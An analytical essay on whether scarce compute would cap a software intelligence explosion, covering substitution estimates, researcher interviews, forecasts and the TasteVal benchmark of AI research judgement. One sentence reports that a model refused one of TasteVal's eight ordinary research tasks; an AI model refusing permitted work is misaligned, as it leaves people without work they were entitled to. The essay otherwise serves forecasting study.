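The five researchers Forethought interviewed agreed more about what limits research than about how far extra thinking could ease that limit. One said experiments were already backed up waiting for chips. Others pointed out that for small experiments, writing the code often takes longer than running it. Faster coding would therefore allow many more small tests but help less with large runs.

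The interviewers asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if 30 fast copies of every employee made particular improvements. The table gives the answers as multiples of normal speed. Some answers about better use of people and chips refer to the whole project, not just the experimental part.

| Interviewee | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better use of people and chips | Overall pace of AI progress |
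|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 over the next 3 years' worth of progress, 2–2.5 over 10 |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | Less than for bugs | More than for bugs | About the same as for bugs | 3.3 over 5 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 | 20 over 60 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" faster | Little effect | 10 over 3, 2.5–3.3 over 10 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 | 3 over 3, 5–10 over 10 |

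Interviewee 3 expected better organisation alone to make projects 10 to 100 times faster, while interviewee 5 expected a 5% gain. They had worked at similar companies and were imagining the same situation. Interviewee 5's four improvements multiply to a speed-up of about 1.5 times at most, well below that person's estimate for the overall pace. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as quicker coding and analysis or better ideas. Interviewees 4 and 5 also disagreed about whether the speed-up would fade or build over time.

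The imagined company in the interviews had extra chips for running the copies, so the estimates don't account for copies and experiments competing for chips. With a fixed supply, the copies would have used some of the compute for experiments, and the estimates should have been lower.

A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted by Inference Magazine, approached the matter from the other side and guessed what more compute would do. With ten times the compute, the Gemini programme would go "maybe five times faster". If the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to some power, that power is

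log 5 / log 10 ≈ 0.70.

So 1% more compute would make research about 0.7% faster, and doubling compute would make it about 1.6 times as fast. The 0.7 is the elasticity of the pace of research with respect to compute, not σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

The difference matters greatly for a million automated researchers. The calculations here assume that doubling both compute and labour would double the pace of research. If σ is 1, compute has an exponent of 0.7 and labour 0.3, so a million times the labour would make research just over 60 times faster. If ρ is −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71), the researcher's guess implies a weight of about 0.79 on compute, and no amount of extra labour could make research more than 1.8 times faster. Both results fit the guess equally well. The guess suggests that Gemini was short of compute, but it gives little indication of how much abundant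 cheap labour would speed up research. Estimating that speed-up requires the formal estimates of substitution.

With σ at 1, the guess also roughly implies how a company should divide its research compute. If automated researchers did nearly all the thinking and their output grew in proportion to the compute they ran on, progress would be fastest with 70% of the compute used for experiments and 30% for running the researchers. Giving the researchers 90% would slow progress to about a third of that pace. Running no automated researchers would stop progress unless people did the thinking.

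This reasoning relies heavily on an offhand remark. Ten times the compute would also have let the Gemini team train larger models, and the researcher may have counted that as going faster.

### Working with few chips

Another approach is to compare people who have a lot of compute with people who have little. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, while many academics share a handful. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) examined what academics could do with so few. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 chips in three days. The paper found that four chips could train it in 18 days with more efficient settings, which is less than half the chip time but takes six times as long. A doctoral student who ran nothing else for four years could repeat that training run about 80 times.

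Many academics respond to a shortage of compute by working on something else. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that purely academic teams were doing a smaller share of the research on topics that need a lot of compute, especially large general-purpose models. Academics increasingly built on models that companies had trained and released. Counting papers would not reveal this change, because a researcher may publish as many papers as before on a different subject. Surveys can miss it too, because someone who chose a topic that needs few chips may truthfully answer that chips are not a problem.

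Companies outside the lead face the same shortage but have less freedom to change what they work on. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its models under American export controls, which barred it from buying Nvidia's best chips. It used the H800 instead, which has slower connections between chips. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, and on some tests R1 came close to OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, although the figure for o1 is largely guesswork.

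Part of the explanation is that DeepSeek's researchers worked on saving compute because it was scarce. They developed a way to compress what a model has to keep in memory while reading a long text. They also found a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute because it scores several answers to the same question against one another instead of training a second model as a judge.

But DeepSeek also knew from OpenAI's release of o1 that models of this kind worked, so it did not have to pay for that discovery. Its widely reported figure of $5.6 million for training V3, the model it built R1 on, excluded the research and experiments before the final run. If DeepSeek divided its budget as MiniMax and Z.ai did, the full cost was several times higher.

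Epoch AI doubts that ingenuity can generally make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Transformers (the design behind nearly all language models) and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips. Companies with fewer chips can train on the answers of better models, which may cut the compute they need several-fold, but somebody has to train the better models first. Comparing companies by how many chips they have has the same flaw as the comparisons of universities, because the richest companies also hire many of the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. DeepSeek is also an unusual case, known because it succeeded, and there are no case studies of the many companies that had few chips and produced nothing notable.

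A team can also run short of compute inside a company that has plenty. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new superalignment team a fifth of the compute the company had secured so far, to be provided over four years. The team was to study how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and was finding it harder and harder to get its research done. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never provided the promised fifth.

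The amount of compute the team received is not public. The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it acquired later. A fifth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2023 would have been about 1% of its computing power two years later. The promised share may have been larger than that, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

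In academia, the compute shortage seems mainly to have changed what people studied. At DeepSeek it encouraged valuable work on efficiency, while according to Leike it simply held the superalignment team back. The effects may have differed because some researchers were freer than others to choose their problem. An academic can switch to a topic that needs less compute and still have a successful career, which isn't an option for a team with a fixed goal that requires large experiments.

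A company with a million automated researchers and too few chips could also move most of them to work that needs little compute. Forethought's interviewees suggested improving the prompts and software through which people use existing models, or fine-tuning (giving a trained model a little extra training for a special purpose). One said that a lack of talent holds fine-tuning back more than a lack of compute does. But some of this work would run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already achieves half of the maximum possible efficiency, perfect code could only double its efficiency.

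## Whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute

If the Gemini researcher's guess about compute is right, a million times the cognitive labour could make research 60 times faster or less than twice as fast, depending on σ. To find out which, somebody has to measure how well thinking replaces compute in AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate from company data.

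### How better algorithms become more researchers

In their model, a company's algorithms improve according to

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. F is research effort, which the constant-elasticity formula calculates from research compute (K) and cognitive labour (L). θ (theta) is a scaling constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. At φ = 1, the same effort improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year. Below 1, the percentage shrinks as the easy ideas run out, and above 1 it grows. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

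Now suppose that an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, and that running one copy takes c units of compute. With K_inf units of inference compute, the company can run A × K_inf / c copies, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If research doubles A while the stock of chips stays fixed, twice as many automated researchers can work on the next doubling.

Once the copies far outnumber the human staff, the equation takes the form dA/dt = constant × A^m, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(m−1). Growth slows as the algorithms get better if m is below 1, but speeds up if m is above 1. In the second case, the equation implies that A becomes infinite at a finite date. No real technology can do that, so progress would instead keep accelerating until it met some limit outside the model. The value of m depends on σ.

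* **σ below 1:** Compute puts a ceiling on research effort, so F approaches a constant however many copies the company runs. That leaves m = φ, and explosive growth requires φ > 1.
* **σ equal to 1:** F is K^α × L^(1−α), where α is the weight of compute. Since L grows in proportion to A, explosive growth requires φ + (1−α)λ > 1.
* **σ above 1:** Labour can replace compute, so F eventually grows in proportion to L. Explosive growth requires φ + λ > 1.

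If φ were above 1, a fixed staff of human researchers would already be making ever faster progress without automation. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they conclude that a software intelligence explosion is plausible only if σ is at least 1.

A σ of 0.5 and a σ of 0.99 both rule out explosive growth, but they allow very different speedups before research levels off. With equal weights, a σ of 0.5 limits research to twice today's pace, while a σ of 0.99 limits it to 2^99 times today's pace, which is too high to matter in practice.

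### What four companies' budgets imply

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 firm-years of data (one company in one year counts as one) on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will shift towards whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. Compute per employee should then double if σ is 1, rise 1.6-fold if σ is 0.7 and stay the same if σ is 0.

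Compute per employee rose much faster than the relative price of compute fell. The estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. At that value, halving the relative price of compute would multiply compute per employee by six.

But a machine-learning researcher may need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest models, and these have required more compute as the models have grown. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run (research compute divided by the compute of its training runs). The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

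The answer depends on whether the input is defined as raw compute or as near-frontier experiments. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. Raw compute was getting cheaper, and companies spend a larger share on an input that is getting cheaper only if it can replace others, so under the first definition compute and researchers can substitute for each other. Near-frontier experiments, though, were getting more expensive, because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Spending a larger share on something whose price is rising suggests that the companies could not replace it with more researchers.

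The data on research compute are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure, a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. A different constant ratio would not change their estimates, but if the true ratio varied over time, both estimates could be wrong. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because Epoch AI's estimates for the same year imply that OpenAI spent far more on other research than on final training runs.

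A fixed ratio especially weakens the estimate for near-frontier experiments. It makes the number of these experiments constant by assumption, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Training compute then cancels out of the equation, and the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices at a given size of training run.

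The estimate for raw compute is not very stable either. With data only from 2020 onwards, σ fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for better algorithms making compute effectively cheaper, it fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold and would rule out explosive growth. It would still allow a lot of acceleration, since the ceiling with equal weights is about 325 times today's pace. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

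### A number borrowed from factories

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have both worked at Epoch AI, are among those who expect a shortage of compute to stop a software intelligence explosion early. The informal version of their argument is that machine learning depends on experiments, which automated researchers can make more efficient only up to a point. After that, each new idea takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows if the stock of chips is fixed.

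A 2025 essay from Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes, used the σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that a software-driven acceleration would end after "less than an order of magnitude" of improvement in efficiency.

Forethought was unsure where that last figure came from, but the model above can produce it. Suppose that φ is 0 and λ is 1, so that doubling the quality of the algorithms halves the percentage gain from a given effort. If σ is about 0.7 and the weights are equal, research effort can't exceed 5.7 times its present level. Progress would start at 5.7 times today's pace and slow to today's pace by the time the algorithms were 5.7 times as efficient. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, this would take about nine months and deliver gains that would otherwise take about 19 months.

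The ceiling on the pace of research depends heavily on the value of ρ, which is borrowed from other industries. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for those industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, those values imply ceilings from just under 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

### Are AI experiments like factory machines?

Forethought gives several reasons why compute might limit AI research less than machines limit a factory. One is that σ tends to be higher in the long run, and automated researchers who think fast might reach the long run quickly. However, the long-run estimates come from economies in which firms also bought new machines as they reorganised, whereas a company with a fixed stock of chips could change only its methods.

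Unlimited automated researchers could in principle replace all experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, but this would make the compute shortage worse. Automated researchers run on chips, and a chip needs far less compute to do the arithmetic directly than to run a language model that works it out step by step.

Extrapolation is another problem for the sceptics. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula over the many factors of ten that a software intelligence explosion would involve. This is good reason to distrust a precise ceiling of 5.7, but the true ceiling could as easily be lower as higher.

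The most important reply to the sceptical argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow with A, whereas the sceptical argument depends on some essential input staying fixed. Doubling both inputs in the constant-elasticity formula doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the condition for explosive growth becomes φ + λ > 1 even when σ is far below 1.

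A sceptic can answer that near-frontier experiments are the essential input, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute they need. A training run that uses a tenth of a company's chips still uses a tenth of them when the algorithms improve, but it produces a better model. Whitfill and Wu make the same point about their second version, where algorithmic progress improves experiments and training runs equally and so leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The disagreement about σ therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that shrink relative to the biggest models.

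Forethought offers some historical evidence that more researchers can make up for scarce compute. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, but algorithms have kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in training compute, against 3.3-fold for the stock of chips. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, the number of possible frontier-sized runs would fall by almost four fifths in five years. With ρ at −0.4, this would lower the ceiling on the pace of progress from 5.7 to about 1.2 times the original pace, so even an unlimited supply of new researchers could barely have kept progress steady.

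This is fairly strong evidence against a σ near zero, but it has two weaknesses. The companies making most of the progress have been increasing their share of the world's compute, so their number of near-frontier experiments has probably fallen much less than the world total. Progress also may not have stayed steady. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the data give only an average rate of improvement over several years, which could hide a slowdown.

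A company could also build smaller final models. If it built them with a thousandth of the compute available, it could run a thousand times as many experiments close to full size. Its algorithms would have to improve a thousandfold to make up for the smaller models. That would take a little over six years if they improved threefold a year, but less than eight months at ten times that pace. The plan fails if researchers can't tell from small models whether a method works, as with human feedback on GPT-1.

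Forethought also thinks the borrowed ceilings are too low. It considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited researchers could do so much to design better experiments and stop failing ones early. Its interviews give only limited support for this. With 900 times the labour and a ρ of −0.4, the formula predicts a speed-up of 4.8, and four of the five interviewees gave at least one estimate below that. However, they were considering more and faster copies of existing staff, and more intelligent researchers might gain more from the same compute.

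Finally, there may be several routes to better AI, and more researchers could make up for scarce compute if just one of them uses little compute and can improve AI enough on its own. Researchers might, for example, improve the software around existing models or use those models to generate better training data. But if each route improves a different necessary part of the system, the result would be only a temporary growth spurt of the kind that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

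Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, defining one as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year on existing hardware. Its earlier *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumed a ρ of zero. The later note suggests that the difference hardly matters early on, but with a thousand times the labour, the pace is already about three times higher at a ρ of zero than at −0.2.

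### What a slower company would achieve

One can imagine taking researchers away instead of adding them. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, equivalent to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| Company | Research staff | Ability | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | No better than today's median | 1 week |
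| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Today's mix | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All world-class | 50 years, through thinking 50 times as fast |

SlowCorp would presumably get much less done than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is about as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so it should also progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. Slow staff could cripple a company while fast staff barely helped it only if the benefits of more labour happened to run out at today's amount, which would need explaining.

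The constant-elasticity formula offers such an explanation. Greenblatt and Lifland's allowances for crowding make the difference in effective labour about 150-fold in each direction, leaving aside ability. If compute and labour have equal weights at NormalCorp, the formula gives these results:

| Value of ρ | 150 times less labour | 150 times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 36 times slower | 4.1 times faster |
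| −0.2 | 22 times slower | 6.7 times faster |
| 0 | 12 times slower | 12 times faster |

When compute and labour are complements, losing labour slows research much more than gaining labour speeds it up. So someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would be only about four times as fast as NormalCorp. The SlowCorp example is a strong argument against the view that labour hardly matters, but a weaker one against the view that compute and labour are currently in balance.

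Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection with the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is similarly balanced. Compute for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition network, and remained useful throughout. Companies also cannot hire people who think 50 times as fast, so they have had no chance to find the best balance between compute and that kind of labour.

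Their other answer is to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as many chips. Those aliens could worry that thinking faster would help them little, but human experience suggests they would be wrong. Unless there is some reason to think human speed is special, the next increase in speed should help about as much as the last.

There are some reasons to believe it, however. The ten-million-fold growth in compute took more than a decade, which gave researchers time to invent larger models and new kinds of experiment to use it. A sudden increase in labour would leave no such time to adapt, though fast automated researchers might need less of it. SlowCorp also looks worse than it should because people picture it using today's methods. A company that had always been short of labour would have adapted by automating more of its routine work and learning to train models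 faster. There is also direct evidence about the present balance between labour and compute. The interviewee's experiments already had to wait for chips, and the Gemini researcher expected large gains from more compute. If compute is already the scarcer input, the gain from faster staff would be even smaller than in the table.

### Whether ideas run out faster than researchers multiply

Even if compute doesn't limit progress, explosive growth still requires φ + λ > 1. Economists usually write β for 1 − φ, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^r. When r is above 1, improvements in the algorithms more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates.

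The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* used the records of Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and estimate how much playing strength it adds. With the number of tests as the research input, the estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below the threshold of 1, but only by about one standard error. Median estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1, but they relied on a single average growth rate for each field. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3.

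Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for three areas of AI, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was entirely above the threshold of 1, running from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both included values below 1.

Counts of papers are a poor measure of research effort because they miss ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI's inputs after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. With two thirds of the weight on compute, these figures give an r of about 0.96. But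 this measure ignores research done outside OpenAI, and if that effort grew more slowly, the true r is higher.

Estimates of r also need a larger correction, because compute and labour grew together in the past, while only labour would grow in a software intelligence explosion. If σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, r has to be divided by three. Every central estimate then falls below 1, and explosive growth would need an r above 3.

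In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how much progress would accelerate without that correction. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

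With the correction, λ falls to about 0.47, and each doubling would take 46% longer than the last. The nine doublings that take 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation would then take more than 23 years. Their calculation is also sensitive to the starting speed. If efficiency grows threefold a year, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the tenfold acceleration takes almost two and a half years. The λ of 1.40 is odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would immediately make progress 2.6 times faster. Whitfill and Wu's model rules this out by requiring λ to be at most 1.

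But the correction assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for useful experiments. If they do, some of the lost growth comes back. With r at 1.4, close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, σ at 1 and two thirds of the weight on compute, progress would accelerate if each doubling of efficiency let a company run at least 1.5 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. With σ below 1, the company would have to run at least 1.6 times as many. So acceleration is possible even when compute and labour are complements, provided the compute needed per experiment falls quickly enough.

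Historical estimates of r may also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the weight of compute. Chan and colleagues point out that some algorithms, such as the transformer, bring large gains only at large scale, so part of the progress credited to research may be due to growing compute. That would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, which would make them too low. They also measure how efficiently companies train models, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently companies run them.

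### Other models and recent reviews

Some models assume an answer to the question about compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Its forecasts depend on this assumption and are not evidence for it. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a model, which Ho and Whitfill describe, in which the current quality of software limits how much new research effort can achieve at once. This model avoids the absurd result that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, but is harder to estimate.

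Cunningham and colleagues ask how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity now, and whether that is enough to produce an equally large improvement next time. This lets them avoid choosing a formula for how researchers substitute for compute. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report, the current figure is around 9%, and it has been rising.

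The threshold depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for all stages of training combined. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold would be about 7%, and AI progress would already have passed it. Their method also measures only the present strength of the feedback. If σ is below 1, the feedback will weaken as labour becomes abundant.

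Chan and colleagues, who include academics and senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed the evidence on compute and call it mixed. They say it is unclear whether experiments must grow as the largest models do, but they still conclude that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

Forecasters seem more doubtful. METR (2025), which tests AI systems, asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, how much automated research would speed up progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters supposed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. They gave an 18% chance that AI would then soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. That threefold acceleration is much smaller than those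 considered by Greenblatt or by Chan and colleagues.

### Experiments that could measure σ

AI companies could settle much of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They also suggest a cheaper survey, which would ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The survey would probably reveal little about ρ, because merely doubling labour has almost the same effect whether ρ is −0.4 or zero.

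Automated researchers make a better test possible, because a company can give a team a hundred times as much AI labour without hiring anyone. With compute fixed, a hundredfold increase in total labour would make the team about 3.9 times faster if ρ is −0.4 and 10 times faster if ρ is zero. The automated researchers would have to be able to replace people in every part of the research. Otherwise, the experiment would measure their weaknesses instead of the shortage of compute.

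Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. This would help to show whether useful experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Only a few organisations could check the result at the largest scale, because that takes enough compute for a frontier training run.

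## Whether better judgement makes each experiment count for more

In the production functions in the previous section, an hour on a chip is equally useful whoever decides what to run. In practice, some experiments settle an important question, while others confirm what everyone expected or produce a result that nobody can interpret. When the number of experiments is fixed, progress depends on how many of them researchers learn something from.

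Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) illustrates this with a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of the ten, and a superstar from three. Hiring additional very good researchers hardly helps, because they all get the same two insights. Epoch AI uses the example to explain how a small difference in ability could produce a huge difference in pay.

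The example depends on the very good researchers learning the same things. If each of them instead had an independent 20% chance of learning from each experiment, two of them together would average 3.6 insights, more than the superstar, and five would average 6.7. A group of people with varied training might get some of this benefit. Copies of one automated researcher would probably get less, because they would tend to notice and miss the same things.

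The constant-elasticity formula can represent judgement as a number that multiplies experiment compute, so doubling judgement has the same effect as doubling the chips available for experiments. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, this would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to 11.3 times today's pace, which adding copies could not do.

Better judgement does not remove the need for experiments. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical reasoner that is inhumanly fast and has as much general knowledge as the rest of the world combined. Even this reasoner would have to run experiments to discover anything new, although good reasoning might help it choose better experiments and get results sooner.

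### Guesses about the value of judgement

Until recently, forecasters had to guess at the value of judgement. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the research behind a scenario called AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They expected AI to master carrying out experiments first, because code is easier to check than a choice of experiment and there is more code to learn from.

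One estimate is that AI systems as good as the best human coders, but 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast, would speed up progress in AI software 5-fold. If the systems also matched the best human researchers at everything else, the speedup would be 25-fold. The difference reflects both how fast the systems would make choices and how good those choices would be.

The figure of 25 relies mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers hypothetical questions. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland got 417 with another method, which considered particular improvements such as better prioritisation and less wasted compute. Forethought expects that matching the best human researcher would be worth much more than having 30 average ones.

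In one of these surveys, researchers said that having only a tenth of their compute would slow their progress by about 40%. If all experiments were equally valuable, losing nine tenths of them would slow progress by 90%. The researchers therefore seem to think they could mostly tell in advance which experiments matter, or could learn nearly as much from smaller ones. Their answer is hard to reconcile with the Gemini researcher's guess that ten times the compute would make research five times faster, because extra experiments should be worth less than the ones a team already chooses to run. The two estimates would be easier to reconcile if that guess included the benefit of larger models.

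### Choosing experiments for a set task

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of research judgement directly. They gave AI models and human experts the same research problems and compared how much experiment compute each needed to reach the same result.

TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they had not used. Whoever attempts it starts with about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages and chooses 500 million tokens to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error, with every language counting equally. The collection contains about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text four or five times. Whoever does the task has to decide whether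 the repetition is worth it, which pages to throw away, and which of these questions to test with an experiment.

The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran it and reported the results without drawing conclusions. The model never wrote experiment code itself, so that the test would separate judgement from programming skill. Human experts used the same coding agent, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The models' thinking did not count towards the 40 hours.

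Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

A model's efficiency is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. Since two attempts rarely end with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn used the final score of the weaker one. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached after 20, the model's efficiency is 2. They averaged efficiency over six attempts per task and then over the tasks, with a further step to compare models far from the human level.

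Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison is demanding because the model's figure averages all its attempts, while the human figure uses only the best attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 1.7 and 1.6, though their intervals included 1.

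The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since, while their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Opus 5.5 typically matched the best expert with less than half the compute, but after the full 40 hours its result was only 14% better, measured from a weak starting solution. If both trends continued for another year, efficiency would rise 16-fold and final scores about 1.8-fold. The efficiency gains would help a company reach a known level of performance with less compute, but a company trying to go beyond what anyone has achieved would care more about final scores.

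The same experiments offer some evidence on whether thinking can replace compute. Claude Opus 5.0 had an efficiency of 0.58 at its lowest thinking setting and 1.29 at its highest, so with more thinking it needed less than half the experiment compute to reach a given score, although both figures are uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn then made the model keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Efficiency rose by another 38%, which could be due to chance, but total cost rose by 53%.

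Researchers can save compute by predicting results, since an experiment with a predictable outcome is not worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. The best model's accuracy was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the highest that random variation allows.

The models still had weaknesses as experimenters. The strongest human experts began by repeating the same training run to measure how much the result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea halfway through.

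TasteVal's tasks are also easier to judge than most frontier research. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and involves little random variation, and no task needs more than one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, frontier researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, and a model that depends on a ready-made one would lose some of its advantage there.

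If the trend does carry over to frontier research, it changes a calculation from the previous section, in which Cunningham and colleagues found that AI does not yet raise research productivity enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They left judgement out. Jaffe and Sherburn add it and find that progress would sustain its own acceleration for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. Their result assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress could not sustain its acceleration once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

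### Finding a new training method

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, AI agents work on a more open problem: they start with a working method for training language models and try to invent a better one. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the agents' inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers had published too recently for the tested models to have seen.

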